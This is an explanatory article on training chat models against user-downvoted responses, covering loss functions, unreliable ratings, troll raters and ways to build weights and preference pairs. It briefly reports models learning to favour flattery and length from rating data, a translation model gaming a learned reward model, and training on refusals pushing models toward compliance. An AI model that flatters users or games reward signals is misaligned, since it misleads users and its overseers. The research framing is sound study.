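# Using low-rated responses from deployed assistants as negative training examples

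## What does it mean to train on a response that users rated badly?

Most chat assistants let people rate an answer, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and sometimes with one to five stars. A low-rated response is one that a user gave a thumbs-down or few stars. The company that runs the assistant can keep these responses and use them as negative examples the next time it trains the underlying language model. Training on a negative example makes the model less likely to give that response to that prompt.

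Users can rate a response with one click, so the data is easy to collect. But a low rating only marks the response as bad and doesn't show what a good one would have been.

A user asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The assistant replies with six paragraphs on bacteria, containers and reheating, ending with "about two weeks", and the user gives it one star. The answer is wrong. According to Tasting Table's *How Long Cooked Rice Can Safely Stay In The Refrigerator*, Consumer Reports gives three to four days, and the US Department of Agriculture sets the same limit for leftovers in general. But the star alone doesn't show whether the user objected to the number or to the six paragraphs. The user may not have known that two weeks was wrong and may just have wanted one line. Another user might have welcomed the detail. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts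 such differences in taste among the complications of learning from noisy user feedback.

### Probabilities, losses and gradient steps

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers write this as π(y | x), where π is the model, x is the prompt and y is the response.

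If the four tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the reply has probability 0.18. For long responses the product becomes absurdly small. Suppose the rice answer runs to 400 tokens and each had a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole is then on the order of 10⁻³⁹, even though the model found every single token quite likely. Logarithms make such numbers manageable, because they turn the product into a sum:

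log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This is the log-probability of the response, which is zero if the model is certain to give that response and negative otherwise. For the rice answer it is about −89.

Developers train a model by lowering its loss, a number they compute from the model's probabilities and a training example. They define the loss so that a lower value means the model is closer to what they want. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a gradient step, the training program works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, then changes them all a little. Because the same weights produce every answer, a step taken on a question about rice also slightly changes the answers about pasta, in ways that are hard to predict.

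### Imitating, comparing and pushing down

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a prompt x and a response y worth imitating, and the loss is −log π(y | x). Each gradient step makes that response more probable. The loss cannot fall below zero, which it would reach if the model gave the response with probability 1. For the rice question, someone would write "three to four days" and train the model on that answer.

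A preference pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The loss depends on the gap between their log-probabilities, and it falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such a loss contrastive because it is computed by comparing examples, not from each one separately. He contrasts it with fine-tuning, which trains a model token by token towards a specific response. Preference training works on whole responses and teaches the model what a better one looks like and which types to avoid. A developer could mark the six paragraphs as rejected and "three to four days" as chosen, but somebody would have to supply the chosen response, because the user who gave one star did not.

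A bad rating is a label on a single response, with nothing to compare it to. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls such labels point-wise feedback; another common name is unpaired feedback. The most direct way to train on a badly rated response is to flip the sign of the imitation loss, so that it becomes +log π(y | x). Gradient steps on this loss change the weights so that the response becomes less probable. As its probability approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum at which training would naturally stop.

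Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, deal with this by adding a brake. Their method, from Google DeepMind, maximises a sum of three terms:

α · (average log π of good responses) − (1 − α) · (average log π of bad responses) − β · (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before training. α sets the relative influence of good and bad examples, and β sets how closely the new model is kept to the reference model. The researchers report that learning from good examples alone works with β at zero, but learning from bad examples alone requires β above zero.

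This follows from their derivation, in which the target distribution for good labels is the reference model's own, reweighted by each response's probability of success. For bad labels, they replace that probability with one minus the probability of failure. The target is then the reference model's distribution with the bad responses removed, so everything else about it has to come from the reference model. If that model rarely answers correctly when asked how long rice keeps, removing one wrong answer does not teach it the right one.

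### Why a bad example carries less than a good one

A bad example rules out one response but, unlike a good example, doesn't give the model one to produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 400 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but many are fluent replies to the rice question, such as "ten days", "a month", "about two weeks" without the six paragraphs, or the six paragraphs with the right number at the end. The one-star rating is consistent with all of these replies being good or all of them being bad.

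*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) measures how well classifiers learn from negative labels alone, in a much smaller setting than a deployed assistant. The researchers trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits using only labels such as "this is not a 7". With two classes, such a label is as informative as an ordinary one, because ruling out one class leaves only the other. With three classes, the classifiers still reached about 95% accuracy. With all ten digits, they reached between 56% and 59%, even though they had more training images. Part of that drop must come from the task itself, since ten digits are harder to tell apart than three with any kind of label. Even 56% is far above the 10% expected from random guessing, so the classifiers did learn something from the negative labels.

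The theory also supports this. One of the error bounds that Ishida and colleagues derive has a term that grows in proportion to the number of classes minus one and shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Going from three classes to ten therefore requires about twenty times as many examples to keep that term the same size. If each possible 400-token response counts as a class, there are too many classes for any dataset to keep the term small.

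The comparison with digits is too pessimistic in two ways. An image of a 7 has only one right label, while thousands of wordings would answer the rice question well. Ishida and colleagues also picked the excluded class at random, whereas a user rates a response the model actually produced, which is where a correction helps most. Still, lowering the probability of only that exact response would achieve almost nothing, because the model could change one word and say two weeks again. A negative example is useful only to the extent that its effect spreads to similar responses through the shared weights, and the star rating doesn't show which kind of similarity matters. The effect might spread to other long answers or to other wrong ones. It is also unclear where the lost probability goes.

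Ishida and colleagues accepted weak labels because choosing the right class from a long list is slow, while answering a yes-or-no question about one class is quick. They suggested asking crowdworkers whether an image belongs to a randomly picked class, then treating a yes as an ordinary label and a no as a negative one. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an assistant's answer works in much the same way, since people can reject a paragraph on food safety even if they couldn't write a correct one.

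### From a click to a new model

The user types the question about rice. The software samples one of the many answers the model could have produced and shows it to the user. The user clicks one star, and the company's servers store the rating with the conversation. Developers later filter the log, for example to remove personal details, and turn some of what remains into training examples. They train a new version of the model and deploy it, and users start rating that version.

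OpenAI and Anthropic disclose some of what happens to rated responses. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. It first takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for commercial products, the company stores the whole conversation, including settings such as custom styles, for up to five years. Anthropic separates the feedback from user and customer IDs before using it, and may train models on it. Neither page specifies whether a response with a thumbs-down is used as a negative example, as half of a preference pair or only in a quality statistic.

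Only the response that the software served gets a rating. If the model had answered "three to four days" in one line, the user might have given five stars, but the log contains nothing about an answer that was never shown. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns the payout only of the lever he pulls. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, studied such logs from systems like web search and ad placement and described them as biased and incomplete. The logs over-represent the outputs the old system was most likely to produce and lack feedback on everything else. For an assistant, the bias gets worse with time, because the model in training is usually newer than the model that produced the rated responses. Responses from the model now in training are called on-policy, and those from an older or different model are called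 off-policy.

Swaminathan and Joachims also show that scoring a new model on logged penalties can be misleading. Suppose a five-star response has a penalty of 0 and a one-star response has a penalty of 1. The new model's score is the sum of the logged penalties, each multiplied by the new model's probability of giving that response divided by the old model's. A model that gives zero probability to every response in the log gets the best possible score, even though it has dropped the five-star responses along with the one-star ones and nobody has checked what it produces instead.

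Their remedy is to shift the scale so that the best response earns −1 and the worst 0. Lower is still better, so a model can now improve its score only by repeating well-rated responses. The calculation cautiously treats any response outside the log as no better than the worst one in it. But the new scale also limits what a model can learn from low ratings. The one-star rice answer now adds exactly zero to the score, so it can lose probability only when better-rated answers gain some.

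### Where the practice came from

Developers wanted to learn from a chatbot's own users well before ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), from Stanford and Facebook AI Research, describes a "self-feeding chatbot". The researchers asked crowdworkers to chat with a small bot and rate each of its replies from 1 to 5. They counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the two groups apart. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 of these examples to estimate from a conversation whether the person was satisfied.

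Hancock and colleagues then simulated deployment, again with crowdworkers. As long as the classifier's score stayed high, the person's next message became an example for the bot to imitate. When the score dropped, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the researchers trained it to predict the answer as a second task. The bot used low ratings to decide when to ask for help, and the researchers never trained it to make a badly rated reply less likely.

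The bot was tested on picking the real human reply out of 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between humans, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages from satisfied people and 60,000 answers to the question "what should I have said?" raised this to 39.7%. Starting from 131,000 human examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 of the answers helped about as much as 60,000 of the messages, even though almost half of the answers were suggestions, instructions or lists of options that the bot could not have used as replies without changes.

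Training the bot to imitate its own replies reduced its accuracy, which fell from 30.3% to 22.7% even when the researchers kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the other person. They also found failures much easier to spot than successes. Dissatisfied people tend to write the same few things ("what are you talking about?"), but after an excellent reply the conversation just carries on. A classifier trained on more than 34,000 examples could not identify excellent replies reliably enough to be useful. The percentages are no guide to present-day assistants, because the bot chose from about 128,000 stored replies instead of composing its own.

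After OpenAI released ChatGPT, other companies opened their own models to the public through the browser, with buttons for rating answers. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes how users, whose writing had long ended up in training data without their involvement, could now take part actively and voluntarily by submitting feedback on individual answers. Hancock and colleagues had relied on asking users what the assistant should have said, but a thumbs-down can be logged without that information.

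*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) returns to what users write, using follow-up messages such as a complaint from a user who asked for a yes or no and got something else. The method computes the probability of each token in the original reply with and without the complaint in context. The tokens that become less probable when the complaint is included are likely the ones that caused the problem. This method can't be used for the rice user, who left a star but no message.

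## How far can a low rating be trusted?

Using the rice answer as a negative example means assuming that its one-star rating is accurate. Researchers at eBay could check whether users' ratings are accurate, because the site collects them on a task that experts can also judge.

### Stars on translated product titles

eBay translates product titles automatically. Shoppers who hover over a translated title see the original and can rate the translation with one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, took 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish, which had about 148,000 ratings between them. Where several people had rated the same title, the researchers averaged their ratings. Half of the titles had five stars.

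Three bilingual experts then also rated 1,000 of the translations. They followed written instructions, such as to give one star if important information was missing or badly distorted, while the shoppers had no instructions. Spearman's rank correlation between the shoppers' and the experts' average ratings was −0.05, where 1 means that both sets of ratings put the titles in the same order and about 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

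The experts hardly agreed with each other either. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.12. Their ratings are therefore a poor standard for judging the shoppers' ratings. However, kappa can understate agreement on star ratings, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

Kreutzer and colleagues gave three more annotators an easier task. They saw a title, its translation and a shopper's rating, and only had to agree or disagree with the rating. Kappa rose to 0.45. By majority vote, the annotators agreed with 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, and they tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. They would probably have accepted a larger share of the full log, because the researchers had balanced the sample, which made low ratings more common in it than on the site. But a developer looking for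 negative examples needs the low ratings to be reliable.

One of the disputed titles was for bean seeds. Shoppers gave it an average of 1.0, and the experts gave it 4.66. The annotators called the shoppers' rating incorrect. Yet the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and split the variety name "Purple King", moving "King" to the end of the title. A Spanish speaker looking for beans could fairly call that a bad translation, so the experts may have dismissed some low ratings that were right.

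The researchers also trained a translation model on the star ratings. Before this training, the model had never seen product titles and scored 28.38 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely translations overlap with human ones. They used the ratings as rewards and subtracted the running average, so that training made translations with below-average ratings less likely. The model ended at 28.19, the same score it reached when they assigned the ratings to the translations at random.

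Training a reward model to predict the star ratings didn't help. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the real ratings (0.12), and it overrated translations with major faults. The translation model learned to get higher predicted ratings, but its BLEU score stayed about the same.

The model improved a lot when the researchers trained it to imitate translations from the log. Its score rose to 34.35 with only the five-star translations, 34.16 with a random selection of the same size, and 34.47 with the entire log. These differences are not statistically significant. The model benefited from seeing product titles, but knowing which ones had five stars added nothing measurable.

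Clicks were more useful than star ratings. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 164,000 cases in which the shopper clicked on one of these titles, and rewarded the model for using words from the shopper's query. Unlike a star rating, the query contained a word the shopper would have preferred. For example, someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another word for lock, so the reward favoured "candado". A measure of how well the titles matched the queries rose from 46.0 for the original model to 68.1, compared with 63.2 for a model that imitated the clicked titles. BLEU was barely higher, at 34.52 against 34.39.

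Shoppers have little reason to think hard about a title's wording. People who ask an assistant a question at least want the answer, so their ratings could be more careful.

### Who rates, and how

In Amazon's Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge, teams built voice assistants that talked people through recipes and home repairs. The assistants asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features* (Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães, 2023) reports that only about 10% of users gave one. Of the 1,681 rated conversations in the study, 38% received a five and 19% a one. People with strong opinions are probably more likely to give a rating, so the ratings may not reflect what the other 90% thought. Each rating also covered an entire conversation, about nine turns on average, so a one doesn't show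 which reply was at fault.

Ferreira and colleagues trained a model to predict from a conversation whether its rating would be good (4 or 5) or bad (1 to 3). It was right about 70% of the time, while always guessing "good" would have been right 54% of the time. They went through 50 of its errors. In 12, the user had given a low rating even though the assistant had handled every request correctly, and in 7 the user had given a high rating to a conversation that went badly. Those 19 cases come from a test set of only 169 conversations, which may well contain more misleading ratings because the researchers only looked at conversations that the model got wrong.

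*Constraining Participation* covers text chat, with a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, and just over half of that group said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers were looking for people who give feedback, so these shares don't represent users in general. Within the sample, though, daily users were more likely than others to have used the buttons, so a company that trains on thumbs probably learns more from its heavy users than from occasional ones. Users also couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, so someone who gave the rice answer a thumbs-up couldn't withdraw it after finding out a week later that the answer was wrong.

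### What a low star can be about

The survey asked people who had written comments to OpenAI which kind of feedback was most useful, and they mostly named bugs, wrong information, speed and the quality of responses. A thumbs-down could be about any of these. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the eBay stars partly reflected the product, its photo or how the purchase had gone. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* considers badly written prompts and refusals as other possible causes of negative feedback.

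| Reason for the low star | Example | What would have been better |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Rice keeps for "about two weeks" | "Three to four days" |
| Tone | A lecture about kitchen hygiene | The same facts without the lecture |
| Length | Six paragraphs for a simple question | One line |
| Correct refusal | The assistant won't write a fake doctor's note | Nothing the user would have liked |
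| Slow reply | The right answer after a full minute | The same answer, sooner |
| The product | The app logs the user out | The same answer in an app that works |
| The user's own mistake | The user typed "ice" instead of "rice" | Asking what the user meant |

When a response gets a low rating because it is false, too long or in the wrong tone, the fault is in the text, so training against it at least targets a real problem. If the user was reacting to a slow server or an app failure, the text was fine and training makes a good answer less likely. If the response was a correct refusal, training against it makes the model more likely to comply next time. Often the log doesn't show which of these happened. In one low-rated conversation that Ferreira and colleagues reconstruct, the speech recogniser turned "dye hair" into "die hair", which caused the search that followed to go wrong.

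Users' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models and can choose "both are bad". For pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes on English prompts rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. The share also rose in every other language with enough votes to measure, and changes to the voting page did not explain the trend. If people now expect more, as the title suggests, a two-year log may contain one-star answers that would have received two or three stars at the start.

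### Failures that nobody complains about

Many bad answers never get a low rating. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT exchanges from 2023 and 2024. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, to label the conversations, and it found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many users left, and others accepted a wrong answer that the model had given with complete confidence. Another 12% of the failures were visible, for example because the user complained, and 9% were mixed.

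The 79% is probably too high as an estimate of how often users miss or ignore a failure. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also looked for complaints in the text, not for clicks on a rating button, which some of the silent users might have pressed. The labels also come from an AI model, Opus. GPT-5.4 agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations, but two models can make the same mistake.

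Four newer models then answered 2,000 of the WildChat prompts. Failures fell from about 42% to under 10%, and the large majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so complaints could hardly have appeared.

Visible failures were most concentrated in software development, where users can run the code and see whether it works. Users often can't tell whether a food safety answer such as "two weeks" is correct, so the absence of a low rating there is probably weaker evidence of a right answer than a low rating on code is of a wrong one.

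AI judges are also an imperfect standard for evaluating user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares improved responses that a model produced with and without the user's feedback. The responses produced with feedback resolved more of the issues, but an AI judge preferred those produced without it. Some of the evidence that user feedback is worthless may therefore reflect what AI judges overlook. However, this applies to written feedback, which contains far more information than a star rating.

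### Training on failures that users were polite about

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps training on its users' reactions for weeks. The models were small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and attempted 30 tasks a day. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and every night Kongsilp fine-tuned the model on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran this 127 times with different judges, and some runs lasted a year. One judge knew the true outcome of each attempt, while another was a separate small model that saw only the user's request and reaction.

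Some of the runs used a simulated online shop. When the model was trained on whether it had actually succeeded, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. When a judge rated shoppers' reactions instead, the model's score could collapse on the first night. One simulated shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left after the assistant had failed to buy anything, and the judge gave this its top score. In three of the five runs with that version of the judge, the model's score fell to between 0 and 3 overnight, after training on one to three such polite farewells.

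Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs stayed fairly close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, but declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of the attempts they had trained on were failures, and the cause of the decline is unknown.

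The improved judge did much worse on a customer-service benchmark, where the simulated customers couldn't see the database that the assistant was supposed to change. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it had not completed the task. The judge read such thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's exam score fell from 23% to 4%. When the true outcome was used instead of the judge, the score still fell, from 23% to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant.

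Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a Spearman correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a cleaner test, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs judged by user reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it had never trained on anything.

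This single-author preprint used only simulated users. Kongsilp wrote the rules for the shoppers' behaviour and so decided how often they would be polite about a failure. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase, which may be weak evidence about larger models and subtler skills. Training also relied mainly on imitating accepted attempts, so the experiments are about undeserved praise and don't measure the damage from undeserved low ratings.

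But real users also can't mark down a fault they don't notice. If they object to long answers but miss errors, training on their ratings could make a model's answers shorter without making them more accurate. The rice user might have given five stars to an answer that said only "about two weeks".

### Bad-faith raters

Some users give false feedback on purpose, and others click without reading. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. In their benchmark, users label chat messages as safe or unsafe, a binary signal like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They took messages with known labels and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were trolls, who flipped the label 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and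 tested it on correctly labelled ones, where random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

To find suspicious labels, other classifiers were each trained on part of the data and used to predict the labels in the rest. A label counted as suspicious if it differed from the prediction, and a user counted as suspicious if too many of their labels did.

| Treatment of the data | Error rate |
|---|---|
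| No trolls in the data | 4% |
| Keep everything the trolls contributed | 31% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 12% |
| Remove the troll data with perfect knowledge | 8% |

Only removing suspicious users works less well because it also discards their correct labels and keeps everyone else's wrong ones. The combined method also cut the error rate from 22% to 10% when trolls called everything unsafe, much like a user who gives every answer a thumbs-down.

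The three filtering methods that took users into account failed against trolls who wrote unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled all of them safe. The error rate was between 28% and 38% with these methods, compared with 21% without any filtering. Ju and colleagues consider such trolls a realistic threat, and none of their methods solved the problem.

They also tested two of the methods on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers had marked which messages were bad, and considering a user's other messages again helped to find them. In a larger set of messages to the bot, crowdworkers judged 31% to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. These figures describe only what people wrote to the bot, and people who wrote bad messages may still have rated its answers honestly.

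Trolls are presumably much rarer among a real assistant's users than in a benchmark where they make up half. But research in 2025 found that a few users' votes can shift a model for everyone, so even a few trolls could do damage.

Judging raters by their record requires several ratings from the same person, and the rice user may rate only one answer. Anthropic would have to run such a filter before separating the feedback from user IDs. The filter also can't distinguish a troll from an honest person with unusual taste, because both keep disagreeing with the predictions. When Ju and colleagues ran theirs on data without trolls, removing suspicious users raised the error rate from 4% to 6%.

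## How are star ratings turned into negative examples and pairs?

Suppose a developer has filtered out the obvious trolls and has 1,000 rated responses left: 550 with five stars, 120 with four, 60 with three, 70 with two and 200 with one. The mean is 3.75. These numbers are invented, but most of the ratings are at the two ends of the scale, as in the TaskBot conversations. A training program can't use the stars as they are. The developer must first specify which responses it should make less likely, and perhaps how strongly.

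### Choosing a cut-off

The simplest method treats every response at or below a certain number of stars as a negative example. A cut-off of one star gives 200 negative examples, two stars gives 270 and three stars gives 330. Raising the cut-off from one star to three gives 65% more negatives, but users may have found the extra answers merely mediocre.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) went further in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They converted the helpfulness scores in a public dataset into simulated thumbs ratings, counting a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. In the example, this rule would produce 450 negatives, including 120 four-star answers, whose users were probably fairly happy.

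Some developers discard ratings in the middle of the scale. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, used ratings of Alana, their university's entry in Amazon's 2017 competition for voice chatbots. They counted 4 and 5 as good and 1 and 2 as bad, and dropped the 3s as ambiguous. They found that stricter thresholds left too little data and looser ones gave too weak a training signal. Their rule would split the 1,000 ratings into 670 good responses, 270 bad ones and 60 unused ones. Kongsilp used a scale with no middle score. The judge could score a user's reaction as 100, 80, 20 or 0, or leave it without a score if it was unclear.

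There is no agreed meaning for three stars, which Ferreira and colleagues counted as bad and Hancock and colleagues as satisfied.

### Subtracting the mean

A cut-off also treats one star and two stars as equally bad. To keep the difference, a developer can give each response a weight, which sets how strongly training changes its probability and in which direction. Raw star ratings make poor weights. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes the problem with rescaling five-point ratings to run from 0 to 1. One star becomes 0, so the worst responses have no effect on training. Two stars become 0.25, and because that weight is positive, training makes those responses more likely.

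Developers can fix this by subtracting the mean, as in the eBay study, so that below-average responses get negative weights. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017), in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*, did so in a competition where translation systems received a simulated quality score for one translation per sentence and never saw a correct one. They subtracted the running average of all scores so far:

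weight of response k = score of response k − (sum of the first k scores) / k

They found that this helped their learning systems. The overall mean of the 1,000 ratings is 3.75, which gives the weights in the third column below.

| Stars | Responses | Weight after subtracting 3.75 | Weight for a user whose own mean is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 550 | +1.25 | +3 |
| 4 | 120 | +0.25 | +2 |
| 3 | 60 | −0.75 | +1 |
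| 2 | 70 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | −2.75 | −1 |

The one-star responses make up 61% of the 330 negatives but account for 77% of the negative weight. The weights also depend on the assistant's mean rating. If a better model raised the mean to 4.2, a four-star answer would get a weight of −0.2, and training would make the model less likely to give an answer that the user liked.

The last column corrects for strict and lenient users by subtracting each user's mean rating. A three-star rating from a user who averages two gives the response a positive weight, while a four-star rating from a user who averages 4.8 gives it a negative weight.

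After the eBay study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured how much this correction helps. Sixteen university students rated English translations of German text on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then subtracted each student's mean rating and divided by the student's standard deviation, so that people who used the whole scale didn't count for more than people who stayed near the middle. Agreement rose to 0.28. It was much higher, at 0.51, among the eight students who were most consistent on 200 translations they had rated twice. A company can rarely check its users this way, because they have no reason to rate the same answer twice.

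Subtracting each rater's mean is also riskier in a product. The students all rated the same set of translations, so a student with a low mean was a strict rater. Users of an assistant rate answers to their own questions, so someone with a mean of 2.0 may be strict, or may ask mostly about tax law and get bad answers. In the second case, subtracting the mean can turn mediocre tax advice into a positive example.

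Subtracting each user's mean also gives zero weight to the rating of anyone who rates only once. The rice user's only rating is one star, so their mean is one star and the rice answer's weight is zero. One fix is to calculate each user's mean as if they had already given five ratings of 3.75. The rice user's mean becomes 3.29 and the answer's weight −2.29, while the five added ratings barely change the mean of someone with a hundred real ones.

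### Finding the reply that a rating belongs to

A thumbs-down usually applies to one reply, but some products ask for a single rating at the end of a conversation. In a study by Shalyminov and colleagues, Alexa users rated how much they would like to speak with the bot again, and fewer than half of the conversations got a rating. The researchers gave every reply the rating of its conversation. They reasoned that most replies in a good conversation are good, and that with enough conversations, the really bad replies would appear mainly in those with low ratings.

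Copying a conversation's rating to each of its replies creates many wrong labels. If each of the 200 one-star ratings covered ten replies, the developer would have 2,000 negative examples. If only one reply in each conversation was bad, 1,800 of those examples would be mislabeled.

Shalyminov and colleagues used the copied ratings to train a ranker, a model that picks the best of several candidate replies. They tested it on pairs, each containing a reply that a user had praised and a random reply from elsewhere in the data. The ranker chose the praised reply 84.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for hand-written rules, so the ratings contained some information. But a ranker trained only to predict how long a conversation would last reached 82.4% with the same amount of data and 87% with more. Random replies are also easy to reject, so a ranker could do well on this test and still be unable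 to find the reply that ruined a conversation.

A reasonable alternative is to blame the last few replies more than the early ones. When Ferreira and colleagues shortened long conversations by cutting the end instead of the beginning, their rating predictor's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 63.9%. They suggest the last turns may have more influence on users' ratings. Conversations may also tend to end soon after something goes wrong.

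Ratings attached to a single reply have a similar problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how Meta trained its chat models on production data, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it. Models trained to predict these ratings favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to rate replies at the end of a chat, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, and the models learned to favour flattery. The models also relied too heavily on how happy the user had seemed in earlier turns.

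Developers can avoid the question by paying people to judge each reply. In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) did this for a Google Assistant feature about animals, with crowd raters scoring every utterance the system selected. Such scores are much easier to assign, but they come from hired raters rather than the people who wanted the answer.

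### Cleaning the list

Deployed assistants repeat themselves. If 40 of the 200 one-star responses were the same stock refusal, a fifth of the negative examples would train the model to make that one sentence less likely. A developer can keep one copy of each repeated response and give it the average of the ratings the copies received. In the Amazon product data that Sokolov and colleagues used, about 11% of the sentence pairs were duplicates.

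Shalyminov and colleagues removed scripted material such as quiz games. They also dropped conversations with fewer than three turns, which often began when someone set off the device by accident, and the longest ones, where some users kept repeating themselves. The very short and very long conversations made up about 14% of their data.

The developer needs a rule for unsafe content that doesn't depend on star ratings. If the assistant wrote a fake doctor's note and got five stars, the note should not become a positive example. The developer should also keep correct refusals out of the negative examples, even if they got one star.

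### A label, a weight or a pair

After these steps, the one-star rice answer can enter training in three forms. The first is the prompt and response with the label "bad", which *UNA* (2024) represents as a score of 0, with 1 for a thumbs-up. The second is the same prompt and response with a signed weight such as −2.75. The third is as the rejected response in a preference pair. The log already contains everything needed for the first two forms, but a pair also requires a better answer to the same prompt.

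A pair also discards the size of the difference between the two ratings, so five stars versus one star is treated the same as five versus four. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) keeps this difference in the training example. According to its mathematical analysis, this can speed up learning if the ratings are consistent with the preferences, even when the ratings contain some noise.

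When 14 students compared pairs of translations, agreement was 0.24, almost the same as the 0.23 for five-point ratings. These results don't support the common view, repeated in the paper's introduction, that people give less noisy feedback when they compare two answers than when they rate one. Kreutzer and colleagues could improve the ratings by correcting for each student's habits, but they had no equivalent correction for comparisons. The students found it especially hard to choose between two translations that were similar or similarly bad.

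### Why logs seldom contain pairs

The prompt for a reply is the whole conversation so far, including any earlier questions and settings. Hundreds of people may ask how long cooked rice keeps, but their prompts differ if one has just asked about sushi and another has told the assistant to answer in French. Shalyminov and colleagues found that, even with more than 200,000 conversations, a bad response typically had no good response with exactly the same context. So the 270 bad and 670 good responses in the example might not yield a single pair.

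Regenerated answers are the most natural exception. A user who dislikes an answer can often press a button to get another one for the same context. If the user gives the first answer one star and the second five, the log contains a complete pair. But this requires the user to rate both answers. The second answer may be no better than the first, so treating every regenerated answer as the winner would add pairs to the training data in which both answers are wrong.

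A company can also show two answers side by side and ask the user to choose. This guarantees that both answers share the same context, but the user has to read two answers instead of one. The choice doesn't show whether the preferred answer was any good. A user offered "two weeks" and "ten days" for the rice might pick ten days, and the developer would then have a wrong answer marked as chosen.

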